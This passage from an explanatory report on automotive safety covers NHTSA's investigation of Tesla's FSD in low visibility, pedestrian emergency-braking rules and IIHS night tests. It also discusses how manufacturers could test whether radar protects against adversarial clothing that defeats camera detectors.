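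The investigation was still open at its latest recorded step, on 2 July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site 快科技 relays a report by the news site Electrek. If this second-hand account is accurate, the document may show what Tesla's engineers thought of driving without radar. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used federal filings to report further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, though these did not necessarily happen in poor visibility.

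According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an engineering analysis means that NHTSA thinks the problem may be real and significant. NHTSA has not yet found that the cars are defective. The nine incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the distance driven with FSD in fog is not public and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's records miss some crashes. But they do show that the system does not always warn the driver in time.

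### What official tests cover

Regulators and rating bodies test the whole car, so they don't need to work out how a detector's misses lead to collisions. In the US, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on new cars and light trucks. Systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA finalizes new safety rule*. Jalopnik gives 2029 as the starting date. The tests use a mannequin built to a federal specification as the pedestrian.

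The darkness requirement matters because nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in the dark. Earlier braking systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating when IIHS introduced a night test, and that manufacturers have since been working on the problem.

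Passing tests in daylight and darkness does not show that a car can cope with fog or reflective strips. The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in an earlier IIHS night test, where the mannequins wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that testing organisations around the world use standardised mannequins, which may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin. They recommend varying the clothes, and manufacturers' response to the night test suggests that this would work.

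### Taking credit for the rest of the vehicle

A manufacturer can reasonably argue that its safety case is about collisions, so it should take the tracker, the radar and the driver into account. The traffic sign tests support this, because nearly all the attacks that worked on a detector failed on a production car. A manufacturer whose radar can trigger the brakes without the camera has good reason to expect adversarial clothing to fail on its cars too.

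The counterargument is that these defences also need evidence, because they can fail in the same conditions as the camera. A car's memory for signs doesn't protect pedestrians, and Tesla's visibility warning sometimes came too late in the conditions it was built for. In the reflective-clothing trials, testers found the whole car's weakness only because they changed the mannequin's clothes. A safety case author who relies on radar against adversarial clothing therefore needs braking tests with a person or mannequin in that clothing, at the speeds in the ODD and with the software that will be sold.

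IIHS ran about four times the 42 trials that a 7% limit requires, so a manufacturer could run 42 independent approaches for each of several printed outfits, including some with patterns computed on its own detector. It should also repeat the tests with the radar switched off. If the car stops equally well without radar, the tests give little evidence about whether the radar would help against a better pattern.
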